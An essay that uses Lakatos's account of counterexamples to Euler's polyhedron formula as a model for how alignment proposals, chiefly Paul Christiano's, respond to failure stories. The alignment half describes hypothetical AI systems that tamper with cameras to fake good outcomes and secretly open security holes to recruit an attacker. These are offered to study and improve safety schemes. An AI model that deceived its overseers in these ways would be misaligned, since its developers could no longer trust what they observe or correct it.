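# Lakatos's Proofs and Refutations as a model of how alignment proposals respond to counterexamples

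## Euler's formula and the counterexamples that troubled it

*Proofs and Refutations* is a philosophical dialogue by Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher of mathematics and science. It is about what mathematicians do when they find a counterexample to a claim they thought they had proved. Lakatos worked through one long example, a formula about solids with flat faces that Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750, and named the ways mathematicians respond. They can give up the claim, argue that the counterexample doesn't count, narrow the claim, or go back to the proof and look for the step that failed.

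Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what their developers intend, are in much the same position when a critic describes a case in which their proposed method would fail. Lakatos's names for the possible responses can help us identify which one a researcher has chosen and judge whether it was a good one. The distinctions are easier to see first with polyhedra, because anyone can settle the facts by counting corners, edges and faces.

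### Where the dialogue came from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives a detailed account of Lakatos's life. In the 1940s he was a committed Stalinist with a post in the Hungarian Ministry of Education, where he judged the political reliability of university teachers. The regime he had helped to establish arrested him in 1950 and sent him to the prison camp at Recsk. After his release in 1953 he made a living at the Mathematics Institute of the Hungarian Academy of Science, partly by translating George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, and where he also first got hold of Karl Popper's works. He walked across the Austrian border in November 1956, after Soviet troops had crushed the Hungarian uprising, and within two months he was a doctoral student at King's College, Cambridge. He taught at the London School of Economics from 1960 until his death.

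Lakatos's thesis drew on both Pólya and Popper. Pólya had revived heuristic, the study of how mathematicians guess results and find proofs. Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, reports that Pólya also suggested the topic, the history of Euler's conjecture about polyhedra. Popper held that science advances by bold conjectures and serious attempts to refute them, and Lakatos's title echoes Popper's "Conjectures and Refutations". Tanswell, Larvor and Rittberg, in *Kneebone and Lakatos*, note that the thesis's acknowledgements also list Hegel, a less welcome influence in Britain at the time, alongside the other two as an "ideological source".

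Lakatos wrote the dialogue in 1958–59 and read it to Popper's seminar in London in March 1959. Currie and the Stanford Encyclopedia date his thesis to 1959, but Lakatos himself gave 1961, which is when Cambridge accepted it according to MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* published the dialogue as four articles in 1963 and 1964. After Lakatos died, John Worrall and Elie Zahar edited the articles and further chapters of the thesis into the 1976 book.

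In the introduction to the first article, *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963), Lakatos argues against what he calls "formalism", the habit of equating mathematics with formal systems, that is, with axioms, rules of inference and whatever follows from them. He used the word broadly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia counts the rival schools of logicism and intuitionism among its targets. If mathematics is only that, it grows by accumulating established theorems, and how anybody came to guess a theorem or discover that a proof was faulty is not a question for philosophy. Lakatos thought this left out most of what mathematicians do. He wrote that mathematics that nobody has yet formalised grows through "the incessant improvement of guesses by speculation and criticism". He presented his case study as a direct challenge to formalism and only an implicit challenge to the older belief that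 mathematics attains certainty.

The dialogue is set in an imaginary classroom, where a Teacher offers a proof and pupils named after Greek letters attack it, defend it and argue about what a polyhedron is. Many of their lines quote or paraphrase real mathematicians, whom Lakatos identifies in footnotes. He calls the dialogue a "rationally reconstructed" history, in which, among other things, events appear out of order. For example, the pupils doubt every step of the proof as soon as they hear it, but Lakatos admits in a footnote that these doubts did not occur to Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who devised the proof, or to many other excellent nineteenth-century mathematicians. Currie thinks the dialogue runs from simple cases to complicated ones because that order helps teaching, and that nobody should be surprised when history doesn't match it. That seems right, but it also means that the order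 of responses in the dialogue is poor evidence that mathematicians generally respond in that order.

### The formula

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid whose surface consists of flat polygons. The "roughly" will turn out to matter a good deal. Write V for the number of its vertices (corners), E for the number of its edges and F for the number of its faces. The class has noticed that a polygon always has as many vertices as edges, and wonders whether anything similar holds one dimension up. After some trial and error the pupils arrive at this:

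V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. The result is also 2 for every prism and pyramid. A prism whose base has *n* sides has 2*n* vertices, 3*n* edges and *n* + 2 faces, and a pyramid on the same base has *n* + 1 vertices, 2*n* edges and *n* + 1 faces. In both cases the *n*'s cancel to leave 2. Lakatos called a polyhedron "Eulerian" if its value of V − E + F is 2. The conjecture (a general claim put forward for proof or refutation) is that all polyhedra are Eulerian.

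Euler tested the formula on prisms, pyramids and other solids, and admitted in 1750 that he had no strict proof. He thought its success in so many cases left no doubt that it held for the rest, and the following year he proposed a proof. Some historians credit René Descartes with discovering the formula first, because a manuscript of about 1639 contains two statements from which it follows at once. Lakatos accepted this only with the qualification that Descartes never put the two statements together. Descartes was still thinking in terms of angles and faces, and Euler saw that edges were worth counting.

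### Cauchy's proof in three steps

The Teacher presents a proof that goes back to Cauchy in 1811. The reader imagines that the polyhedron is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber.

The first step is to cut out one face and stretch the remaining surface flat on the blackboard. Edges may bend and faces may change shape, but no vertex or edge disappears, and the only face lost is the one cut out. So V − E + F is 2 for the solid exactly when it is 1 for the flat network.

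The next step is to draw diagonals across every face of the network that is not already a triangle, until only triangles remain. Each diagonal adds one edge and splits one face into two, so E and F both go up by one and V − E + F stays the same.

The last step is to remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The value stays the same in both cases, because in the first the edge and the face cancel, and in the second the loss is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The final triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The value was therefore also 1 just after the cut, and so 2 for the polyhedron.

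For a cube the counts run as follows.

| Stage | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One face cut out, the rest stretched flat | 8 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| A diagonal across each of the five remaining faces | 8 | 17 | 10 | 1 |
| The last triangle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

After this argument, the pupil Delta says that the class should stop calling the formula a conjecture and call it a theorem. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians agreed with him. Ernest de Jonquières, still defending the formula in 1890, wrote that all indecision should have ended in 1811.

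Three other pupils are less sure, and each of them picks on one step. Alpha asks how anyone knows that *every* polyhedron will lie flat once it has lost a face. Beta asks whether a new diagonal always makes a new face, and Gamma whether those two patterns are really the only ones possible when a triangle goes, and whether the process must end with a single triangle. These are the three lemmas of the proof, a lemma being one of the smaller claims into which a proof breaks the conjecture:

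1. After the removal of one face, the surface of any polyhedron stretches flat without tearing.
2. In the flat network, each new diagonal adds exactly one face.
3. Removing triangles one by one takes away either one edge or two edges and a vertex, until a single triangle is left.

Asked whether he is certain of them, the Teacher answers that of course he isn't.

### What Lakatos meant by a proof

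Alpha objects that the class is worse off than before, because it had one doubtful claim and now has at least three. The Teacher more or less accepts this. He concedes that "proof" may be a misleading name and that the argument does not establish the formula. He still uses the word for a thought-experiment that suggests how to split a conjecture into lemmas.

Lakatos uses the word "proof" in a strange way, and much of the dialogue depends on it. Ordinarily, a proof guarantees its conclusion, so if a proved statement seems to have a counterexample, either the proof or the counterexample must be wrong. In Lakatos's sense, one can "prove" a false conjecture, and doing so may even be useful. The three lemmas give a critic three claims to examine instead of one. They also connect Euler's formula with the behaviour of rubber sheets, which neither Descartes nor Euler had in mind when counting the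 parts of solids.

Currie points out that such a proof contains one more, easily overlooked conjecture, which is that the lemmas together imply the conclusion. The proof can therefore fail either because a lemma is false or because the lemmas are all true but don't imply the conclusion.

### A counterexample to a lemma

Gamma gives the first counterexample, which is very simple. After the second step, the cube's flat network has ten triangles, and Gamma removes one from the inside. Its edges and vertices all stay because they also belong to neighbouring triangles. Only a face is lost, so V − E + F drops from 1 to 0. This shows that the third lemma is false, and by Gamma's account it is false for every polyhedron except the tetrahedron, whose flat network has no inner triangles.

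Gamma's counterexample refutes a lemma in the proof, but the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos called a counterexample *local* if it refutes a lemma and *global* if it refutes the conjecture itself. A counterexample can be both, but one that is only local, like Gamma's, is a criticism of the proof alone.

The Teacher repairs the lemma by adding one word, so that only *boundary* triangles are removed, one by one. He calls this a trifling observation. Gamma replies that it was rather ingenious, but also false. If one removes the triangles of the cube's network in a badly chosen order, the eighth is on the boundary by the time it is removed, but removing it takes away two edges and no vertex. This raises V − E + F from 1 to 2 and leaves two separate triangles.

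The Teacher could now say that by "boundary triangle" he had always meant one whose removal leaves the network in one piece. He considers this but decides it would be dishonest to change his position under cover of "I meant". Instead, he openly states a new lemma, that the triangles can be numbered so that removing them in order leaves V − E + F unchanged until the last one. The pupil Kappa grants that the list of lemmas has improved but objects that the thought-experiment has gone. The original proof and the version with boundary triangles both gave the reader steps to follow, but with the new lemma, the reader knows only that a suitable order exists and has no hint of how to find it.

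Kappa has a point, even if, as another pupil remarks, only the third step of the proof has disappeared. A repaired lemma can survive the known counterexample because it comes close to restating what the proof needs, so its survival is weak evidence for it. The lemma may still be true, and the Teacher replies that claims that look trivially true tend to be refuted quickly, while complicated ones that have been through criticism may be nearer the truth.

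Outside the classroom, Euler noticed a similar difficulty in one of his own proofs and gave the proof up because he could not see how to repair it. Simon Lhuilier later supplied the repair and called it a trifling observation. Cauchy believed that, for any polyhedron, one could always find a suitable triangle to remove. Lakatos connected this belief with Cauchy's inability to imagine a polyhedron that is not topologically a sphere.

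### Two counterexamples to the formula

Alpha can imagine one. Picture a solid cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it, so that the surface of the solid consists of an outer cube and an inner cube that do not touch. There are 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces:

16 − 24 + 12 = 4

Each cube contributes 2 to V − E + F, so the total is 4 instead of the 2 that Euler's formula predicts. These *nested cubes* are therefore a global counterexample. They are also a local one because they refute the first lemma. Removing a face from either cube leaves the other as a closed box that cannot be flattened.

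This object seems to have come from the study of real crystals, not from an attempt to make trouble for the formula. Lhuilier, who published it in 1812–13, got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some translucent crystals had another crystal visible inside them. Twenty years later, Johann Hessel found the same thing in cubes of lead sulphide enclosed in calcium fluoride. These crystals were physical examples of the solids that Euler's formula was meant to help classify.

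The second case is a *picture-frame*, four straight bars joined in a rectangle around an open middle. Lakatos gave only the result, but the count is easy to do. Suppose that the bars have a rectangular cross-section and meet in mitred corners, with a visible line running from each inner corner to the outer one, front and back. Then each bar has 4 faces and there are 16 in all, with 16 vertices and 32 edges:

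16 − 32 + 16 = 0

The value depends on the lines at the corners. Without them, the front and back of the frame are each a single ring-shaped face, so there are 24 edges and 10 faces, and the value is 2 again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which satisfies the formula despite the hole. A mathematician who concluded that the formula fails for solids with holes would therefore exclude some solids that satisfy it.

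The picture-frame also refutes the first lemma, and Lakatos had Alpha explain why. If a surface can be stretched flat after losing a face, one could bend the flat sheet into a round vase and close it with the missing face, making something like a ball. So the first lemma holds for exactly those polyhedra that one could inflate into a sphere. A picture-frame inflates into a ring, or torus, which cannot be stretched into a sphere. Lhuilier knew this example too, but Johann Grunert did not know it fourteen years after Lhuilier's paper, nor did Louis Poinsot forty-five years after it.

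Both solids break a lemma as well as the formula, as one would logically expect. If the lemmas together imply the conjecture and the conjecture is false, at least one lemma must be false, so a global counterexample is a clue to where the proof went wrong. Currie's extra conjecture allows for an exception, in which the formula fails but every stated lemma holds. Lakatos used a plain cylinder to show this. The proof must then have relied on an unstated assumption, or hidden lemma.

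### The responses

The counterexamples make the formula look false as a claim about all polyhedra, and the class disagrees about how to respond. Gamma recommends *surrender*, giving up the conjecture and trying something else, because a single global counterexample is enough to refute it. Delta prefers *monster-barring*, which saves the conjecture by redefining a term so that, for instance, the nested cubes don't count as a polyhedron. Rho uses *monster-adjustment*, accepting the strange object but redescribing it so that a recount of its faces, edges and vertices fits the formula. Beta uses *exception-barring*, accepting the counterexample and restricting the conjecture, either by listing the exceptions (no cavities, no tunnels) or by retreating to a domain he thinks safe, such as convex polyhedra. The Teacher uses *lemma-incorporation*, finding the lemma that the counterexample refutes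 and making it a condition of the conjecture, so that the formula covers only polyhedra whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed.

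## An alignment proposal as a conjecture with a proof

An *alignment scheme* is a proposed way to train or use an AI system so that it does what its developers intend. Its proposer usually gives an argument that it would work. A critic may answer with a *failure story*, a concrete, plausible account of how the scheme produces a misaligned system. This exchange resembles the discussion in Lakatos's classroom closely enough that one can compare the two part by part.

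Paul Christiano is the best person to compare with Lakatos's Teacher, because he has made this kind of exchange into a research method and described it in detail. He heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI. He doesn't use Lakatos's vocabulary, so the comparison is an interpretation of his work.

### A scheme and its lemmas

The simplest scheme Christiano discusses relies on human feedback. An AI system observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

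The conjecture is that this scheme gives an acceptable system whatever models the training produces. To be acceptable, the system must not be "egregiously misaligned", which for Christiano means that it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. It must also be competitive, meaning that it works about as well as a system built without these precautions and costs little more. Otherwise developers will be tempted to leave the precautions out.

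The proof is the argument for why the scheme works. Christiano doesn't set it out as a list, but it needs something like these four lemmas:

1. The first model correctly predicts what the cameras will show.
2. People who watch a predicted video can tell whether the future it shows is a good one.
3. The second model correctly predicts people's ratings.
4. The search finds plans that would get high ratings.

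Christiano's failure story is a counterexample to the second lemma. If the first model understands the world much better than the raters do, some plans might involve gaining influence in ways that are obvious to the model but invisible to people, and using it to tamper with the cameras. The faked video can look better than any future that could really happen, so the search picks the plan that fakes it. Christiano suggests, for example, that a system designing a computing cluster could choose settings that create a security hole nobody would recognise, and send an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker.

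Like the nested cubes, this story is both a local and a global counterexample. It depends on the other three lemmas rather than refuting them, because a system that predicts and searches badly is less likely to find the fake. Better prediction and search would therefore make the problem worse.

A counterexample to the second lemma could also be only local. Suppose the raters don't notice that a robot has put a box on the wrong shelf. They have misjudged the video, so the lemma is false as stated, but nobody would call the robot egregiously misaligned. The developers could keep the conjecture and state the lemma more carefully, as the Teacher did when he specified boundary triangles.

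### Christiano's method

In 2021, Christiano described his method as alternating between thinking of a scheme and thinking of a story in which it fails. He rejects the scheme if any plausible story ends in egregious misalignment or an uncompetitive system, even if that story isn't likely. For example, he thought camera tampering would probably happen eventually but was far from certain, and this was enough for him to keep looking for a better scheme.

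What he does next depends on where he is stuck:

1. If he has no failure story for a class of schemes, he tries to tell one that defeats the whole class.
2. If he can't, he makes the scheme more detailed, which makes it easier to attack. A precise scheme that still has no failure story is ready for someone to build and test.
3. If every scheme looks doomed, he uses the failure stories to design a new one.
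4. If he can't think of a new one, he adds detail to the stories and checks whether they contradict themselves or known facts. He may then add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violate it. One example is his "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy by which a misaligned AI might gain influence.
5. If the stories hold up, he tries to combine them into an argument that alignment is impossible in the worst case. He counts this as a second kind of success.

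The method involves two different conjectures. Write *S* for a scheme and *w* for a plausible world, including the way training turns out in it. The conjecture about one scheme is:

for every *w*, *S* is safe and competitive in *w*

A single failure story refutes this. The more ambitious conjecture is:

there is an *S* such that, for every *w*, *S* is safe and competitive in *w*

Refuting even fifty schemes would not refute the second conjecture. Only a general argument like the one in the last step could do that. Computer scientists have used the same kind of search, which they call counterexample-guided, to write programs automatically. It is easier than considering all schemes and all worlds at once, because the person proposing schemes only has to deal with the stories told so far, and the critic only has to defeat the current scheme.

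*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report on getting a model to disclose what it knows about events that cameras miss, divides the work between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a test case, including how the model works inside. The builder says what the model should learn in that case, and the breaker describes something bad that it could learn instead. The builder may then ask for more details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, or that training would lead to the good result after all. If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new counterexample; otherwise the builder needs a new method.

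The builder may not dismiss a case as unlikely. For example, the breaker in that report assumes that the model reasons with a tidy network of probabilities. The authors expect real models to be much messier, but they see no contradiction in a tidy one, so a method that fails on it loses the round. A possible counterexample is enough in this game, whereas Lakatos's Gamma needed an actual one to declare a conjecture refuted.

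Christiano and colleagues chose this strict standard because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop a replacement. Christiano also thought that the worst case might be easier to study, because thinking of one way a scheme could fail often takes less time than finding out how it behaves in practice, and the examples can be very simple. One reader objected that dealing with *every* plausible story surely requires understanding how the scheme behaves, and that solutions to toy problems often fail on real ones. Christiano replied that no scheme had yet survived even the toy problems, so researchers could work quickly for some time before this became a difficulty.

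In 2021 he put the chance of finding a scheme that survives at 25–50%, an estimate he said came largely from intuition. He thought that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. He also named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about the method. The estimate is for finding a scheme for which he and others can't think of a failure story, though such a story may still exist. Lhuilier published the nested cubes, a counterexample to Euler's formula, about sixty years after Euler discovered the formula.

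### Two attempts to repair the second lemma

If raters can't tell good futures from fakes, an obvious remedy is to help them. In *iterated amplification*, the developers train AI assistants that could, for example, point out consequences of a plan that a person would miss. The assistants might be misaligned, so the developers train them only on tasks that people can split repeatedly, until the pieces are small enough for a person to check directly. AI safety via debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, is a similar proposal. The second lemma is now that people *with assistants* can tell whether a future is good.

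In Christiano's failure story for this family, the system learned to predict the world by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Suppose that this search, run on a huge amount of video, finds a model that can also predict events off camera, such as what code a computer is running. The search was far more complex than anything the trained system can do when answering a question, and its intermediate results are too numerous to memorise, so there is no obvious way to divide the work among assistants. If the developers refuse to use the model, their system isn't competitive. If they use it, the system may again choose a plan that ends with tampered cameras, and the assistants can't get the off-camera information that would expose the tampering.

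Christiano and colleagues give a more general version, which assumes in the scheme's favour that the assistants are honest and as helpful as their abilities and budget allow. Even so, it might take much less computation to train a model that predicts how proteins fold than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Assistants able to teach people everything the first model has learned might therefore take far more computation to train than that model did. The repaired lemma might hold only if developers spend more on training than they are willing to.

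In Christiano's next scheme, *imitative generalization*, the developers search among models that a person can understand, perhaps with assistants' help, instead of letting gradient descent find an incomprehensible model that somebody must then explain. They pick one that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the videos. They hope the person can also use it to work out whether a camera is showing the truth.

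The model that predicts best may not mention anything people care about. It might describe the world in terms of atoms, with a rule for reading the video off them, but not specify which atoms make up a diamond or a robber. Adding that information would make the model more complicated, and so less probable at the outset, without improving its predictions, so the search favors models that leave it out. A person could then predict every pixel with the model and still not know whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano called this story more exotic than the others, and his first version turned out to contradict itself, but the same difficulty arose in a more careful version.

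### What surrender throws away

In each case Christiano gave up the claim that the scheme, as it stood, works in the worst case. This is a kind of surrender, but the surrender Gamma recommends includes forgetting the conjecture altogether, and Christiano kept most of his earlier work. Amplification keeps the human ratings and adds assistants. Imitative generalization can keep the assistants too, and changes how the developers obtain the model. Christiano also kept the story about the cameras and used it to test each new scheme.

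Lakatos's Teacher defends a similar view. He agrees that the nested cubes are a severe criticism of the conjecture but denies that the proof has "completely misfired". He compares it to the voyage of Columbus, who didn't reach India but found something quite interesting. If a proof breaks a conjecture into lemmas, the lemmas remain after the conjecture is refuted, and one can still ask which of them was at fault, a question that someone who surrenders completely never asks. Alpha wants to know what the proof of a false conjecture can possibly prove, and Gamma thinks the comparison with Columbus doesn't work.

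Alpha's question has a fairly good answer for human feedback. The argument gives reason to think the scheme would work if people could judge the outcomes correctly, and Christiano designed both later schemes to make that possible. If he had concluded only that human feedback doesn't work, he would have had no particular reason to try assistants next.

Some alignment researchers defend failed proposals on more general grounds. *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that no current alignment proposal is good enough to bet on but that the field is making progress anyway. The post disagrees with Christiano and colleagues' constraints, their statement of the problem and every solution they propose, but credits them with making others either attempt a solution or explain what is wrong. One commenter replied that the history of science is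 a poor guide here, because alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem, and an idea that turns out to be useful for something else won't do. This is also a good objection to the Teacher's example of Columbus, whose failure to reach India matters only if he had to get there. The objection is weaker against Christiano's sequence, because everything he kept was for use on the original problem.

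It is also hard to say exactly when Christiano surrendered. By about 2016, people had already raised a version of the objection to amplification, asking how it could learn to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Christiano later said that he had probably always been able to tell some failure story about the scheme, and that until mid-2017 he still thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He sees no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. Euler's formula is easier to track because V − E + F = 2 stays the same while Lakatos's class argues about which solids it covers.

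### What became of the programme

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. ARC is still looking for a solution, but by a different route. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganised its work in 2025 around the narrower goal of estimating how a neural network behaves by analysing its structure, and doing this better than is possible by running the network on random inputs.

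This matters for safety because a model's worst actions may be too rare to turn up in random tests. ARC gives a simplified example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

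Christiano, who left ARC to work in government, returned to lead it in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His older figure of 25–50% was for finding any scheme that looks sound on paper, while the newer one is for a particular technical plan with a deadline, so the lower number doesn't represent a fall. The plan depends on the assumptions that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, which he thinks less likely than not.

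Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he describes ARC as a backup for that case. He isn't confident of success even if the methods could work in principle, because developers could still apply them badly. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he cited "the continued difficulty of alignment" among his reasons for expecting serious danger soon (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano, 2026).

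### Conditions that somebody has to make true

One limit of the comparison with mathematics is that a mathematician can simply assume a condition. "If the surface stretches flat after losing a face, then V − E + F = 2" is still true even though picture-frames exist, because the theorem doesn't apply to them. But a developer who has shown that a system is safe *if* people can judge its plans correctly still has to find a way for people to do so. If nobody can, the conditional may be true without making the system safe.

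The same goes for Christiano's assumptions about the world. If he assumes strategy-stealing, he can set aside the stories that violate it and work on the rest. But if the assumption is false, those stories can still happen.

An assumption is less worrying if somebody can check it. Christiano expected most schemes to depend on quantities that only experiments could supply. For instance, a theorist might show that an aligned system costs at most some fixed multiple of an unaligned one, but it matters a lot whether that multiple is 1.01 or 101. He didn't expect a proof of safety. At best he hoped for convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, followed by practical work on a much larger scale than the theory.

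ARC's current plan contains a condition of this kind, that one can find the structure inside a trained network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's numbers were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless in the worst case. According to a later update by an ARC researcher, ARC therefore wants to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it forms. ARC can't assume that the network is intelligible, so it is trying to design a procedure that would make it intelligible.

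### Terms without agreed definitions

The other difference is in the language. Lakatos's Teacher says that a counterexample is objective criticism only if everyone agrees what the terms mean. He had never defined "polyhedron", because he assumed the class could recognise one. In alignment, "misaligned" and "plausible" are similarly undefined, and Christiano admitted his problem statement was "incredibly imprecise".

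Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, pointed out that one can say of any scheme that its developers don't fully control what the model learns, so it may do something terrible in some new situation. If this counts as a failure story, no scheme will survive. Christiano replied that he might well start from such a story, but would then ask what model the training produced, why it did well in training and what leads it to cause harm. He treats the story as plausible while he fills in details, and stops when they contradict each other or he is convinced that someone could fill in the rest. Shah accepted that this could work for Christiano but didn't think he could reproduce the judgement himself. This seems a serious limitation, because two competent people could disagree about whether a scheme has been refuted and have nothing like a count of corners and edges to settle it.

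Christiano and colleagues compare a vague counterexample to an informal proof that a mathematician believes someone could formalise if necessary. If they struggle to make the counterexample precise, they take this as a sign that they have trusted their intuition too far. They also concentrate on clear cases, in which the model gives a plainly wrong answer to a simple question about the world even though it knows better.

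Christiano's main reply to the charge of imprecision is that other fields began the same way. In the early days of modern cryptography, he says, one could describe the method as telling a story about how someone learns something about your secret. These stories only gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which says roughly that seeing the encrypted message doesn't help an efficient attacker work out anything about its contents. Researchers on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, likewise used "cheating" and "learning" informally before they had definitions. He concedes that theorists usually get past this stage quickly, and that one can specify a graph completely but never a story about the world. He thinks this is usually a difference of degree.

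One reader asked why cryptography didn't make him more pessimistic, given that practical systems with security proofs have failed. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe attacks that a given proof doesn't cover, and that people often don't care enough about security to deal with them. He also doubted that the two fields are so similar, because alignment is more about not creating an adversary in the first place. His answer suggests that the breaker would still have work to do once there was a precise definition, and could use it to see which attacks the proof covers and look for others.

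ARC's work since 2025 gives some idea of how far the hardening has gone. Its central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, says that every type of network has an estimator that, given a short explanation of a particular network's structure, estimates its average output at least as well as sampling does. Averaging *n* random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the output's variance divided by *n*, and the estimator must do at least as well in about the time *n* runs would take. ARC noticed that its first version had a loophole, because the "explanation" could simply contain the answer. The current version therefore gives the network a second, randomly chosen input and requires the estimator to do well on average over that input's possible values. A short explanation can't in general list the answers for all of them.

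Those requirements are precise, but the estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Loosely, the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without ever assuming that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. ARC thinks its opinions about what qualifies are strong enough to guide research. The ARC researcher's later update also covers the more ambitious idea of detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. The researcher thinks this would solve the problem of deception by models if it worked, but says nobody has yet turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture.

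## Denying the counterexample by redefinition or reinterpretation

When a term has no agreed definition, the easiest way to deal with a counterexample is to define the term to exclude it, as Delta does in monster-barring. Rho's monster-adjustment redescribes the object instead. Either way, one rejects the counterexample and keeps the claim, which can be reasonable because some supposed counterexamples are mistakes.

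### Delta's definitions

When the class first hears of the nested cubes, Delta calls them a monster, not a polyhedron. Gamma disagrees because they form a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces, which is his definition of a polyhedron. Delta replies that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid. By this definition, the nested cubes are two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each satisfies Euler's formula. He compares them to a pregnant woman, who doesn't refute the claim that human beings have one head.

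Alpha therefore looks for a single connected surface that breaks the formula. Two tetrahedra that share an edge have 6 vertices, 11 edges and 8 faces, so V − E + F is 3. Two that share only a vertex have 7 vertices, 12 edges and 8 faces, which also gives 3. Delta says that of course he didn't mean just *any* system of polygons, and adds two requirements. Exactly two polygons must meet at every edge, which rules out the first pair because four meet at the shared edge. There must also be a path from the inside of any face to the inside of any other that doesn't pass through a vertex, which rules out the second pair.

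The argument goes on like this until Delta has made all of these demands:

| Delta's requirement | What it excludes | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|
| A polyhedron is a surface made of polygons | Nested cubes | 4 |
| Two polygons meet at each edge, and a path that avoids vertices connects any two faces | Two tetrahedra joined at an edge or a vertex | 3 |
| The edges of a polygon meet only at its vertices | A star-polyhedron with 12 star-shaped faces | −6 |
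| Through every point in space runs at least one plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon | The picture-frame | 0 |
| Every edge has two vertices | A cylinder, with 3 faces, 2 circular edges and no vertices | 1 |

Delta redefines "polygon" to exclude the star-polyhedron and "edge" to exclude the cylinder. The Teacher remarks that one can get rid of any counterexample by redefining "polyhedron", the terms that define it, or the terms that define those.

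Lakatos took most of these definitions from real mathematicians. August Möbius used the requirements about edges and paths in 1865, and they still appear in modern textbooks, without any mention of the monsters they were meant to exclude. De Jonquières, who stubbornly defended the formula in 1890, came up with the requirement about planes. His test also excludes some dented solids that could be inflated into a sphere, and Lakatos wondered whether de Jonquières had noticed this.

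Alpha eventually loses patience and suggests defining a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. This "Perfect Definition" would settle the dispute permanently, because no polyhedron could violate the formula. It would also make the formula useless, because we would have to count a solid's vertices, edges and faces before we could call it a polyhedron. Alpha is being sarcastic, but Ludwig Schläfli had seriously rejected the star-polyhedron in 1852 because it doesn't satisfy the formula.

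One can apply Delta's own definitions without working out V − E + F, so it is still a discovery that the solids that fit them satisfy the formula. But he chooses each definition to exclude a counterexample he has just seen, so its success with that case is no reason to expect it to succeed with the next.

Delta also strongly dislikes the monsters. Some of his lines paraphrase an 1893 letter in which Charles Hermite turned away in horror from functions that have no derivatives. Gamma, by contrast, thinks that anyone who wants to understand ordinary polyhedra should study their "lunatic fringe". The pupil Eta has a more respectable motive for monster-barring. At school he read that brilliant mathematicians had proved Euler's theorem and that it nevertheless had exceptions. He resolved the contradiction by deciding that the exceptions were not real polyhedra.

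### Were the critics stretching the word?

Late in the dialogue, a pupil named Pi argues that the class has treated Delta unfairly. The people who first discussed the formula had in mind convex solids and a few mildly dented ones. The conjecture was true for these solids, and the proof was flawless. Critics then widened the meaning of "polyhedron" to include things nobody had meant and announced that the formula was false, but according to Pi they had refuted a different conjecture, which nobody had put forward.

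On this account, Delta was unlucky to inherit a careless definition. When Adrien-Marie Legendre defined a polyhedron in 1794 as any solid with plane faces, he was thinking of the familiar ones and didn't realise how much else his definition covered. Delta then had to keep explaining what everyone had meant, which made it look as if he was changing his position. If Legendre had been more careful, the critics would have been the ones inventing longer and longer definitions to let the monsters in.

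Gamma accepts this and withdraws the charge of dishonesty, but he still thinks the critics did something worthwhile, because they refuted the formula in a more interesting sense than Delta had considered. Beta adds that someone who knows only the familiar solids will find each lemma obvious and never think of making it a condition.

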